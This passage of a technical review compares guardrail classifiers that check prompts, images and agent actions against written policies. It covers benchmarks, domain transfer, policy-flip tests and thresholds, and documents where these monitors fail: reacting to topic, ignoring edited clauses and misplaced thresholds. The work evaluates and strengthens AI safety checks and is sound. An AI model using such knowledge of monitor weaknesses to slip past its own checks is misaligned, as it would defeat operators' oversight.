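| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B, altered policies | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The Llama model improves greatly and, with one billion parameters, matches the eight-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. For Gemma, altered policies only reversed the decline caused by ordinary fine-tuning, so the model ended about where it began. However, its F1 on Aegis rose from 0.82 to 0.87, so an operator who needs both policies would still benefit.

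The last column is better evidence for the method than the safe/unsafe F1, because a model can't name the right finance category just by flagging more prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models named Aegis categories well (0.80) but almost never named the right finance category, perhaps because they kept giving the category numbers they had memorised. Training on altered policies raised both models well above their starting points, but they still scored lower than the much larger Llama Guard 3 8B (0.53) and ShieldGemma 9B (0.62).

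Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation of the training method on the Llama model.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Original examples, duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Categories in a different order | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Categories deleted | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Categories edited or added | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Deleted, and edited or added | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

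Duplicating the examples didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come from the amount of training. Deletion and editing interact strongly. Editing lowers F1 by 4 points on its own but raises it by 6 when added to deletion. The Shapley value is 11 points for deletion and 1 for editing.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result of editing alone to the model becoming too sensitive and labelling every prompt unsafe. This can't be quite right if the other figures are correct, because given the share of safe prompts in the set, a precision of 0.50 means the model flagged at most about two-thirds of them.

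The data suggest that a model trained with editing alone may learn to answer "unsafe" whenever the policy differs from the original, because every altered policy in its training data has that label. It would then also answer "unsafe" under the finance policy, which differs completely from the original. Deletion removes this shortcut because it also produces altered policies with safe prompts. If this is right, each kind of alteration in generated training policies should appear with both labels.

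Some of the improvement may also come from the larger share of unsafe examples, which rises from about 51% to 67% after augmentation and would probably make any model flag more. The duplicated examples don't control for this. A fairer control would have repeated unsafe examples until they made up 67% of the data, without altering any policy.

The method also never trains the model on policy changes that make a forbidden prompt acceptable. Editing makes safe prompts unsafe, and deletion always leaves an unsafe prompt with a category that it violates. Liu and colleagues chose this because an unsafe prompt may violate several categories, which makes it hard to rewrite the policy to permit it. But operators often need such changes. A clinic that answers questions about drug doses, for example, has to permit what a general safety policy forbids.

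Liu and colleagues validated these two models on 800 other FinancialRisk prompts during development, and the instructions to Claude named financial services among the areas to consider for new categories, so finance was not strictly unseen for these models. This does not affect the results of the published guardrails.

The researchers added a medical and a regulatory test set to show that the method works more widely, but the results add little to those from finance. Both sets contain only unsafe prompts. On the regulatory set, the Llama model caught 77% of them after training on altered policies and 60% after ordinary fine-tuning. It caught 90% with no further training, but in that state it flagged nearly everything. On both sets, Llama Guard 3 8B scored about twice as high at naming the category as the model trained on altered policies.

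### Leaving out one website

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used the leave-one-domain-out design. Its model, PolicyGuard-4B (the third of the unrelated systems with that name), reads a rule and a list of an agent's actions on a website and decides whether the actions break the rule.

The researchers built the dataset, PolicyGuardBench, in four steps:

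1. They collected 733 recordings of an agent at work in five domains: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a map, Reddit and the code-hosting service GitLab. Software turned each recording into a list of steps, such as clicking a link or filling in a box.
2. GPT-4o wrote two or three rules for each recording, for example "Do not submit a form without filling mandatory fields". After filtering, 2,195 rules remained.
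3. Software paired rules with recordings from the same domain, partly by similarity of meaning. The researchers also added random pairs in which the agent had not broken the rule.
4. People labelled a sample of the pairs, and an open language model, gpt-oss-120B, imitated them on the rest. The final set has 59,997 pairs, of which 42% are violations.

PolicyGuard-4B averaged 93.3% accuracy on domains included in its training and 90.8% on domains left out, with no left-out domain below 90.2%. This drop of 2.5 percentage points is much smaller than the drop most guardrails showed in finance.

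Leaving a whole domain out of training has an advantage over the benchmark's ordinary test because it also leaves out that domain's rules, which appear in no other domain. The ordinary test uses different recordings for training and testing, but the same rule can appear in both.

The 2.5-point gap is an average across domains with different results. The ordinary test, in which the model trains on all five domains, provides another comparison.

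| Domain | Accuracy with all domains in training | Accuracy with this domain left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| Reddit | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| GitLab | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Shop | 89.8% | 91.7% |

Only the map domain shows a clear loss. Leaving the shop domain out of training is very unlikely to have made the model better at judging it, so the two tests must differ in some other way, probably in their mix of cases. The small differences in the table therefore mean little, but most of these domains do seem to have few rules that a model needs to learn separately.

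This result is less surprising because the five domains have much in common. All are websites where the agent clicks, types and scrolls, and many of the rules concern forms and confirmation steps that any website might have. The shop and its administration pages also make up three-quarters of the data, and training on one prepares a model well for the other. These two domains are much more alike than airline bookings and privacy law.

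### Artefacts that all the domains share

Wen and colleagues argue that the small gap is evidence that artefacts alone don't explain the result. They say PolicyGuard-4B should have done much worse on a new domain if it had relied on domain-specific templates or superficial patterns in the synthetic data.

This holds for patterns that occur in only one domain. But the same model wrote the rules for all five domains, the same software paired them with recordings, and the same model labelled the pairs, so any pattern introduced by GPT-4o or gpt-oss-120B also appears in the held-out domain. The random pairs are one possible source of a shared pattern. A rule unrelated to the recording indicates "no violation" in every domain, and a model can learn this without learning to judge the harder cases.

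The labels may also limit what the test can measure. People who relabelled 287 of the pairs agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time (95% confidence interval about 86% to 93%). PolicyGuard-4B agrees with these labels at least as often as people do. Some of that agreement could come from reproducing the labelling model's mistakes, but the sample is too small to establish this.

Models that never trained on the benchmark are a useful check because they can't have learned its patterns from examples. The scores below are from Wen and colleagues' ordinary test.

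| Model | Trained on the benchmark | F1 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | Yes | 0.88 | 23 ms |
| Qwen3-4B, from which it was built | No | 0.53 | 26 ms |
| Gemma-3-4B | No | 0.78 | 71 ms |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.88 | 51 ms |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.89 | 305 ms |

Larger general models did as well as PolicyGuard-4B without any training on these rules, so most of the benchmark must be solvable by ordinary judgement. This makes the artefact explanation somewhat less likely, but it doesn't show how PolicyGuard-4B solves the benchmark. The result also suggests that the main benefit of training was speed. An operator who could accept a check that takes 51 milliseconds would have done equally well with Gemma-3-12B, without needing any training data.

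Data from a different group provides a better test for artefacts. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests PolicyGuard-4B and several other guardrails on three benchmarks. DynaBench, like PolicyGuardBench, gives the guardrail a written policy with each case. ATBench instead has the guardrail judge whether an agent's actions were safe in general. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
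|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| DynaGuard | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Each of the first three guardrails did best, relative to the others, on the benchmark built by its own developers or by a group that shared members with them. PolicyGuard-4B was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on its own benchmark and 5 points behind it on DynaBench. DynaGuard, which was trained on user-defined policies, scored 0.59 on PolicyGuardBench, slightly below the 0.60 that a guardrail would score by always answering "violation". Both models had learned to check written policies, but much of what they learned applied only to policies and cases written in a familiar way.

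PolicyGuard-4B scored a respectable 0.72 on DynaBench, but Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a guardrail of the same size built to screen prompts and responses, scored 0.70. Training on nearly 50,000 pairs therefore gave PolicyGuard-4B an advantage of perhaps two points over a content filter on policies written by others.

### Adding policies to the training data

Pham and colleagues trained their own model, UniGuard-0.6B, on 1,000 safety cases that a language model rewrote in several forms, including conversations, records of a single agent and records of several agents working together. None of the training data included a policy. UniGuard-0.6B scored 0.65 on PolicyGuardBench, compared with 0.04 for the guardrail it was built from.

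Only about 5 points of the 61-point gain are evidence that the new model can tell violations from permitted actions. The original guardrail called almost everything safe, and always answering "violation" instead would have raised the score to 0.60.

The researchers then added examples generated from PolicyGuardBench's training policies. F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.70 on that benchmark, but by only 0.4 points on DynaBench and 0.1 on ATBench. Training on one group's policies improved results on other policies from that group and made almost no difference elsewhere. Wen and colleagues' leave-one-domain-out test could not have detected this, because all its domains come from one group.

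### Nineteen guardrails and eight domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more domains in *POLY-GUARD* than any of these studies did. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 official documents, such as platform rules, codes of conduct, and the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and AI Act. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote messages that break a given rule. For each of these, a model wrote a message on the same topic with a harmless purpose, so a guardrail can't easily succeed by reacting to the topic.

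The table shows F1 for some of the nineteen guardrails in five of the areas. The set is balanced between safe and unsafe messages, so a guardrail that always answered "unsafe" would score about 0.67.

| Guardrail | EU AI Act | GDPR | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
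| Llama Guard 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Guardrails above 0.67, out of 19 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |

The scores for Amazon's commercial product range from 0.28 to 0.80, so its cybersecurity result alone would be a very misleading guide to how it handles the AI Act. The last row, on rules about generated code, is more discouraging because none of the nineteen guardrails had a higher F1 than a system that blocks everything. A guardrail with a lower F1 may still be preferable to such a system in practice, but these scores give little evidence that the guardrails apply the rules well.

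Some guardrails seem to react to the topic. On the AI Act, WildGuard caught 73% of the unsafe messages, but its F1 of 0.57 implies a precision of about 0.46, so it apparently flagged more safe counterparts than unsafe messages.

Kang, Chen and colleagues find that the Llama Guard series covers more risks with each version, based on its scores under Instagram's rules. But its scores on the two European regulations have fallen since the second version, from 0.64 to 0.33 to 0.06 on GDPR. Meta may have fitted the newer versions more closely to the harms that matter on its own platforms.

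They also find that smaller guardrails can beat larger ones. One of their two examples is Llama Guard 3, where the 1B version has a higher average F1 (0.485) than the 8B version (0.423). But the 1B version's scores are almost exactly what random guessing would produce, and guessing tends to give a higher F1 than seldom flagging anything. In messaging, for instance, the 1B version flagged 44.1% of the unsafe messages and had an F1 of 0.467, while flagging 44.1% of all messages at random would give 0.469.

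### How far the new policy lies from the old

These studies disagree partly because some test a guardrail further from its original domain than others do. PolicyGuard-4B lost 2.5 points when it was tested across websites, while Llama Guard 3 8B lost 12 points when it was switched from violence and hate to market conduct.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern within the finance set. Across seven models, the average miss rate was 57% for impartiality in financial services and 54% for confidential disclosure, but 17% for personal information and 11% for posts that could cause bad headlines. The last two categories overlap considerably with general safety categories, so the researchers conclude that guardrails perform worst on policies that differ most from their training.

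Some categories are harder than others, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no guardrail training, also missed far more in the specialised categories. Comparing it with Llama Guard 3 8B, which is built from it, comes closer to isolating the effect of guardrail training.

| Finance category | Missed by Llama Guard 3 8B | Missed by the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 63% | 39% |
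| Confidential disclosure | 61% | 30% |
| Defamation | 47% | 0% |
| Inappropriate language | 73% | 0% |
| Personal information | 23% | 13% |

The training hurt performance only slightly on personal information, as the theory predicts, but much more on defamation, which is one of the harms Llama Guard 3 was trained to detect. A familiar category name may not help much if the finance policy defines the category differently or the examples differ from those in training. We can't tell from these scores whether the guardrail uses the new definition at all.

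### The same model with different data and prompts

Results for the same model in the same field can also differ between studies. In finance, ShieldGemma 9B scored 0.70 in Liu and colleagues' test and 0.02 in Kang, Chen and colleagues' test. ShieldGemma 2B scored 0.65 in the first and zero in the second. Granite Guardian did well in both, although the two studies tested different sizes of the model.

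The two finance sets differ in topic and source. FinancialRisk came from exercises in which people tried to provoke bad answers from financial applications. It includes inappropriate language and personal information, which ShieldGemma's original training might well help with. Poly-Guard's finance rules concern fraud, insider trading, money laundering and disinformation, and language models generated its messages.

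The prompt could matter even more. Liu and colleagues gave every guardrail the finance definitions. A guardrail that runs with its default categories has no rule against insider trading, so a low score would not show whether the model can apply one. Some products in the Poly-Guard comparison, such as OpenAI's moderation service, have a fixed list of categories. A benchmark of unseen policies needs to report the exact policy text each model received.

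General models are sensitive to the set-up too. On PolicyGuardBench, Wen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4, and Pham and colleagues report 0.63 for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference more likely comes from the prompt wording or how each group converted answers into verdicts, since the newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading rules. This difference is larger than most of the differences between guardrails that these papers discuss.

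### Thresholds that do not carry over

Most guardrails score each input and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and, in general chat, a guardrail scores typical violations 0.9 and harmless messages 0.1. In finance, it might score violations 0.4 and harmless messages 0.05. It still ranks every violation above every harmless message, but it flags nothing, so its recall is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make it flag every violation and no harmless messages.

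Several of the results above seem at least partly due to poorly set thresholds. ShieldGemma 2B's perfect precision and low recall in finance suggest that its threshold was too high for that domain. In Poly-Guard's social media domain, the nineteen guardrails averaged 0.70 precision and 0.48 recall. On PolicyGuardBench, Llama Guard 2 classified nearly everything as safe, while Llama Guard 3, from the same series, classified nearly everything as a violation.

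Pham and colleagues let UniGuard decide a case automatically only if its confidence was above a threshold, and passed the other cases to a person or a stronger model. They chose a threshold for the full model and another for a version trained without a penalty for misplaced confidence, so that each would decide at least 80% of cases in their development data automatically. The table shows what share of cases each version then decided automatically on the new benchmarks.

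| Version | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confidence penalty | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| With the confidence penalty | 78% | 76% | 73% |

With the version that lacked the penalty, a company that had planned to send a fifth of all cases to reviewers would have sent more than half. That version had a higher F1 on the cases it decided (0.80 compared with 0.67 on PolicyGuardBench), presumably because it kept only the easy ones. With every case included, the two versions had nearly the same F1 on all three benchmarks, so F1 alone would not have shown that the threshold had stopped working.

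The penalty compares a model's confidence in one form of a case, such as a prompt, with how reliably it judges the same case in other forms, such as an agent's record. Pham and colleagues measured the result by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The penalty reduced the average calibration error from about 30 points to 8. Temperature scaling, a common correction that rescales a model's scores by one number, left it at 18 when the researchers fitted that number on their development data.

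An operator can fix a misplaced threshold with little effort by labelling a sample of cases from the new domain and using it to choose a new threshold. Retraining is necessary only if the model no longer ranks violations above permitted actions. Researchers can distinguish these two problems by reporting AUC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. None of the four guardrail studies reports AUC for unseen policies, although Kang, Chen and colleagues reasonably explain that several commercial products return only a verdict, without a score.

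*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) addresses a related problem, predicting whether an agent's run will complete its task. It trains a small network, Precog-RM, which receives a few labelled runs for each new task, typically four successes and four failures, and compares the new run with them. The network worked well on new tasks from a benchmark used in training. It also worked on runs from a language model not used in training, with an average AUC of 0.80 after training on one other model's runs and 0.84 after training on two.

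The trained network's AUC fell to the level of an untrained network, or below it, on an unfamiliar benchmark, and training on more of the other benchmarks didn't help. There were only three benchmarks, on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and they measured task completion, which is not the same as policy compliance. But the network had labelled examples from every new task and still couldn't rank the runs any better than before training, so a new threshold would not have helped in this case.

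## Tests that change the policy and keep the input

A verifier can score well in a new domain without using the new policy. Many policies forbid things that most people already consider harmful, such as fraud or threats, and a model with a general notion of harm will flag these whatever the policy text contains. Researchers can detect this with a policy-flip test, in which they keep the input fixed and edit the policy so that the correct verdict changes. A model that judges only by general harm gives the same verdict under both policies, so one of its verdicts must be wrong.

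### One request, two policies

Suppose a man asks a travel company's agent for a customer's itinerary. The customer's profile lists him as her assistant, and the agent proposes to email him the itinerary. One policy allows the agent to share an itinerary only with the traveller. The other also allows the agent to share it with an assistant listed in the traveller's profile.

| Verifier | Under the policy that forbids sharing | Under the policy that permits it | Verdicts right | Pairs right |
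|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats sharing personal data as harmful | Block | Block | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Treats ordinary office requests as harmless | Pass | Pass | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Applies the policy | Block | Pass | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

If a privacy benchmark used only the first policy, the first verifier would look as good as the third. The test here changes only the policy. Poly-Guard's harmless counterparts also make it harder for the first verifier to match the third, but they differ from the forbidden messages in wording and purpose, and a model can learn to react to those differences.

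A paired score counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right, so it is stricter than accuracy. In 100 pairs where changing the policy reverses the correct verdict, a verifier that ignores the policy gets 100 of the 200 verdicts right (50% accuracy) but no complete pairs. Random guessing also has an accuracy of about 50% but gets about 25 pairs right. A verifier with 150 correct verdicts gets from 50 pairs right, if its 50 errors are all in different pairs, to 75, if they fall in the same 25 pairs.

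### Removing and shuffling clauses

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) edited policies in three ways to find out what guardrails take from them. They tested the specialised guardrail DynaGuard-8B and a small general model, Qwen3-4B, with and without its thinking mode (writing out its reasoning before answering). The cases for the first two edits appear to come from DynaBench, where each conversation has a policy of about 14 clauses on average.

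The researchers first removed the whole policy, and the models then called nearly everything safe. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. F1 fell to below 6% for all three, from 27% for Qwen3-4B, 55% for its thinking mode and 57% for DynaGuard-8B. This isn't surprising, because many DynaBench rules concern matters such as using emojis or thanking the customer, which, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafePyramid*, nobody would consider unsafe without a rule.

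Next, the researchers removed only the clauses that a conversation violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% in thinking mode, but DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%.

DynaGuard-8B rarely flags these conversations without a policy, so a general notion of harm can't explain why it still flags so many after the relevant clause is removed. It seems to need a policy, even if that policy lacks the relevant clause. It may be applying one of the remaining clauses too broadly, or it may have learned what a conversation with a violation usually looks like. Some of its "unsafe" verdicts could even be correct, if the conversation breaks another clause and the benchmark's labels don't record it.

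The switching rates are also hard to compare directly. Qwen3-4B's published accuracy and F1 imply that it caught at most about 30% of the violations under the full policy, so it can't have switched on 64% of all violations. The rate is probably the share of violations it had caught. If so, plain Qwen3-4B got both verdicts right in about 4% of all test cases, slightly less often than the specialised guardrail DynaGuard-8B, at about 7%. The thinking mode got both right in about 18%.

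In the third test, the researchers changed the order of the policy clauses in GuardSet-X, another benchmark of written policies. The last column shows how often each model gave the same verdict for every order.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Same verdict throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
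| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict on only about 13% of cases, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, so most of the changes must have been for the worse. The model had probably learned something about where the important clause usually appears. Li and colleagues also cite the large standard deviations of the consistency rates, 31 to 47 points, as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily. These add no information beyond the averages, because each case is either consistent or not, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure follows directly from its average.

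They conclude that specialised training has eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The experiments don't establish this. DynaGuard-8B is twice the size of Qwen3-4B, so Qwen3-4B can't be its base model, and DynaGuard-8B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B even with shuffled clauses. A fair test would run the same probes on DynaGuard's base model.

All three probes are ablations of the verifier's input, and each provides information that an ordinary transfer score does not. Removing the whole policy shows that a model needs some policy text, but the resulting prompt may be unlike any in the model's training data. Removing one clause leaves an ordinary-looking policy but changes the correct answer, so it tests whether the verdict depends on that clause. In contrast, when Kang and colleagues removed the policy text from their agent's verifier, the correct verdicts stayed the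 same, so they could measure only the loss of performance. Shuffling also leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a verifier that applies the rules should give the same verdict in every order. DynaGuard-8B had the highest accuracy of the four models in the original order, but that score did not show how much its accuracy depended on the order.

### LPG on unfamiliar data

Li and colleagues built a guardrail, LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail), from Qwen3-4B. A larger model writes an analysis of the user's intent and the relevant policy clauses. LPG learns to replace this analysis with ten latent tokens, internal states that it never turns into words, before writing a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". Most training cases come with a newly drawn and shuffled list of clauses, so that LPG can't use their order to reach a verdict. On the study's two main benchmarks, LPG took an average of 0.7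 seconds per case, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode.

The table shows F1 on three benchmarks that the researchers did not use to train LPG.

| Model | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 77.9% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 86.3% | 81.1% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2% | 78.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 80.9% | 87.8% |

HarmBench and WildGuardTest cover general harms and have no written policies. The researchers wrote policy lists from the benchmarks' categories and always included the category that an unsafe case violated. A model can therefore do well on both with only a general notion of harm. HarmBench is also a collection of harmful behaviours, so a model that flagged everything would probably score very highly on it.

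PolicyGuardBench is a better test because another group wrote its rules. LPG scored 24 points higher than Qwen3-4B there, but less than one point higher than DynaGuard-4B. None of the three benchmarks edits the policy, so the results don't show whether LPG follows an edited one.

The researchers trained LPG on DynaBench data and then tested it on an edited version of DynaBench. They shuffled the clauses in half of the cases and removed the violated clauses from 30% of the unsafe ones. LPG's accuracy was 72.2%, nearly the same as DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. The published removal and shuffling rates don't include LPG, so there is little direct evidence that it follows an edited policy more reliably.

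Ordinary accuracy is also a poor measure for such a set. Qwen3-4B scored 56.9% on the original DynaBench and 63.1% on the edited version, although the edits should have made the test harder. Removing the violated clauses turns unsafe cases into safe ones, and Qwen3-4B calls most cases safe anyway. A paired score would not have rewarded that tendency.

### Paired scoring for images

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies paired scoring to guardrails that decide whether to allow an image. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with sets of policies to make 2,000 combinations. Each set has one policy for each of seven categories, such as violence, privacy and regulated goods, and an image fails if any of the seven policies blocks it.

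Three vision models record facts about each image, such as whether it contains a readable licence plate, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Code then applies each policy to these facts. A clear photograph of a face, for example, passes a privacy policy for social media but fails one for street maps.

The benchmark has two halves, each with 500 items to block and 500 to pass. The Adaptive split uses 16 policies that also appear in the researchers' training data. The Shift split uses 12 policies from the same seven categories that do not. The paired score, called the Policy Shift Score, works as follows:

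1. Group the items that share an image and a target category.
2. Within each group, find every pair whose correct verdicts differ.
3. Calculate the share of these pairs in which the model gets both verdicts right.
4. Average this share over the groups, so that an image with many policies doesn't dominate.

The researchers trained two models, PolicyShiftGuard-3B and 7B, from general models called Qwen2.5-VL.

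| Model | Adaptive: accuracy | Adaptive: paired | Shift: accuracy | Shift: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.0 | 2.0 | 51.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1 | 4.2 | 52.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |

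On the Adaptive split, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9, higher than GPT-5.4's 57.8. But Qwen's accuracy was 50% and its paired score was 2, about what a model would get by blocking nearly everything. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guardrail, shows the same pattern. Ranking by F1 would have put both models ahead of GPT-5.4, which follows far more of the policy changes.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the highest average over the two splits on all three measures, but much of this lead comes from policies used in its training. On the Shift split, Gemini 3 Flash was 8 points more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard-7B but scored 14 points lower on the paired measure.

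Accuracy and the paired score probably disagree partly because they cover different items. Three of the seven categories have only one policy in the Shift split, so an image can't have opposite verdicts under two policies within any of those categories. These categories contain 294 of the 1,000 items, which count towards accuracy but probably contribute little to the paired score. This would also help explain how PolicyShiftGuard-7B's paired score can be slightly higher than its accuracy.

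Training on matched pairs had mixed effects. In a second stage of training, Song and colleagues showed the model the same image under two policies, one that blocks it and one that permits it, and penalised the model unless its score for blocking was clearly higher under the blocking policy. For the 7B model, this stage raised the paired score from 57.5 to 70.4 on the Shift split but lowered it from 83.1 to 73.8 on the Adaptive split. For the 3B model, it lowered the Shift score from 52.2 to 50.5.

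Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested image guardrails under five levels of strictness and found that training on an extreme policy, such as the first or fifth level, greatly reduced performance on the others. On their benchmark, PolicyShiftGuard-7B had a class-averaged F1 of 61.7, compared with 48.7 for the general model.

### More policy edits for text

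In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) edited rules for a text guardrail that checks agents' actions. They used 30 actions whose correct verdict changes with the edits and 30 controls whose verdict should stay the same. One of the model's two outputs chooses between "compliant" and "violation", and the other between "safe" and "unsafe".

The first output was right under both versions of the rule on 21 of the 30 changed actions and all 30 controls. The second was right on all 30 changed actions but only 24 controls, so a test without controls would have missed its errors. One edit shortened the time a company may keep data from 90 days to 30. The first output still labeled all six affected actions compliant. The second correctly changed its labels for those six, but it also flagged six actions that keep data for only 14 days, which both versions allow.

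A high overall score can also hide a failure if the policy change affects only a few cases. When Hu and colleagues split one category of actions into finer ones, the model was right on 20 of 24 actions but wrong on all four that needed the new categories. Just reversing the order of the categories reduced its score from 23 to 18. The researchers acknowledge that these tests are small, and they wrote the cases themselves.

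Zhang, He and colleagues tested larger policy changes with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The first has plain rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses similar rules in invented terms. A model must name every violated rule. GPT-5.5 gave the exact list in 54.0% of cases with the plain rules, 35.3% with the added exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with the invented terms.

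The drop from the first policy to the second may come mostly from length. The average policy grows from 16 rules to 29. If errors on different rules are independent, an accuracy of about 96% per rule would produce both results. The third policy averages 33 rules, and the same calculation gives about 94% per rule. Invented terms seem to make each rule harder to apply, perhaps because a model can't use what it has already learned about safety.

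Smaller guardrails did much worse with a whole policy. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guardrail that accepts custom policies, gave the exact list in 2.0% of cases with exceptions and conditions. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, the figure rose to 42.3%. DynaGuard-8B still scored zero under that easier procedure.

Other published results are harder to interpret because they don't pair the verdicts. *SingGuard* (2026) presents Ant Group's guardrail for text and images and reports 74.2% accuracy on 2,000 cases with changed rules, compared with 64.7% for a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of these cases should keep the same verdict, so a model can get some of them right without using the new rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that models' decisions to flag posts from the social network Bluesky stayed largely the same as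 the instructions became more detailed, and presents this as a good sign. That is true only if the extra detail should not have changed the decisions, because a model that ignored the detail would be just as stable.

### Limits of edited policies

Editing a policy can produce one that no operator would write. PolicyShiftBench includes a privacy policy for identity checks that blocks every image except those of identity documents and bank cards, so a photograph of a meal counts as a privacy violation. A bank's upload form might well reject that photograph, but as invalid input. The policy covers 150 of the 1,000 Shift items, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 4.7% of those 150 right. That low score may reflect the odd rule more than the model's ability to handle an ordinary change to a privacy policy.

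The verdict labelled correct under the new policy may also be wrong. Human reviewers judged 95% of the PolicyShiftBench items they checked to be sound. If the faults are independent, about one pair in ten contains a faulty item, so even a perfect model might score only about 90%. Exact lists of violated rules are even more likely to contain an error. With 33 rules per policy, a 2% error rate in the labels would put at least one wrong label in about half of the cases. *CoPE* (2025), which trains a model on contradictory policies, therefore requires each policy to dictate one clear answer. Otherwise, it warns, a model could succeed through "guesswork or cultural intuition". But real policies are often vague, so a test that leaves out vague clauses probably overstates how well a verifier would apply a real policy.

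Finally, flipping a policy within one domain doesn't test whether a guardrail works in another. A verifier that handles both itinerary policies can apply a rule about who may receive travel details, but it might still fail in finance because it doesn't recognise insider trading when a customer describes it. Even new policies within familiar categories can be difficult. PolicyShiftGuard-3B lost 25 points of accuracy between the Adaptive and Shift splits, and the 7B model lost 16. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored higher on Shift than on Adaptive, so the losses probably reflect how closely PolicyShiftGuard had fitted the policies in its training data.

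## Trials inside agents in more than one domain

Most guardrails inside agents are not trained on policies, so "transfer" to a new domain means something different for them than for a trained classifier. An operator who moves such a guardrail from airline bookings to retail keeps the software but replaces the prompt, checklist or compiled rules it checks against.

### What can carry over

Suppose a company has a working guardrail for its airline agent and then buys an online shop. The code that intercepts tool calls should work in the shop with little change. The procedure for turning a policy into rules may also work, but the company has to run it again on the shop's policy and have somebody check the result. The company can't reuse most of the rules, because a limit on free bags has no meaning for an order of shoes. Both policies may still require an explicit "yes" before any change. Thresholds,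 such as the refusal rate at which developers investigate a rule, are very easy to copy, even when they don't suit the shop, because an unsuitable number doesn't stop the software from running.

A good result in a second domain is mainly evidence about the code and the procedure. It also depends on the work people did to prepare that domain, which papers seldom measure.

### The dialogue verifier in retail and telecom

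When Kang and colleagues moved the PolicyGuard dialogue verifier from airline to retail and telecom, the code and the prompt template could stay the same, but each domain needed its own checklist, which a language model writes in four steps:

1. It sorts the agent's tools into those that change records and those that only read them.
2. For each tool that changes something, it lists the constraints and requirements in the policy, such as offering insurance before a booking.
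3. It writes a separate file of rules that span several tools, for people to review.
4. A reviewing model compares the lists with the policy and corrects them.

The table shows how many tasks the agent completed in all four trials, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier.

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 23 | 68 | 22 |
| Verifier with policy text and conversation | 24 | 62 | 17 |
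| Verifier with the checklist added | 29 | 69 | 23 |

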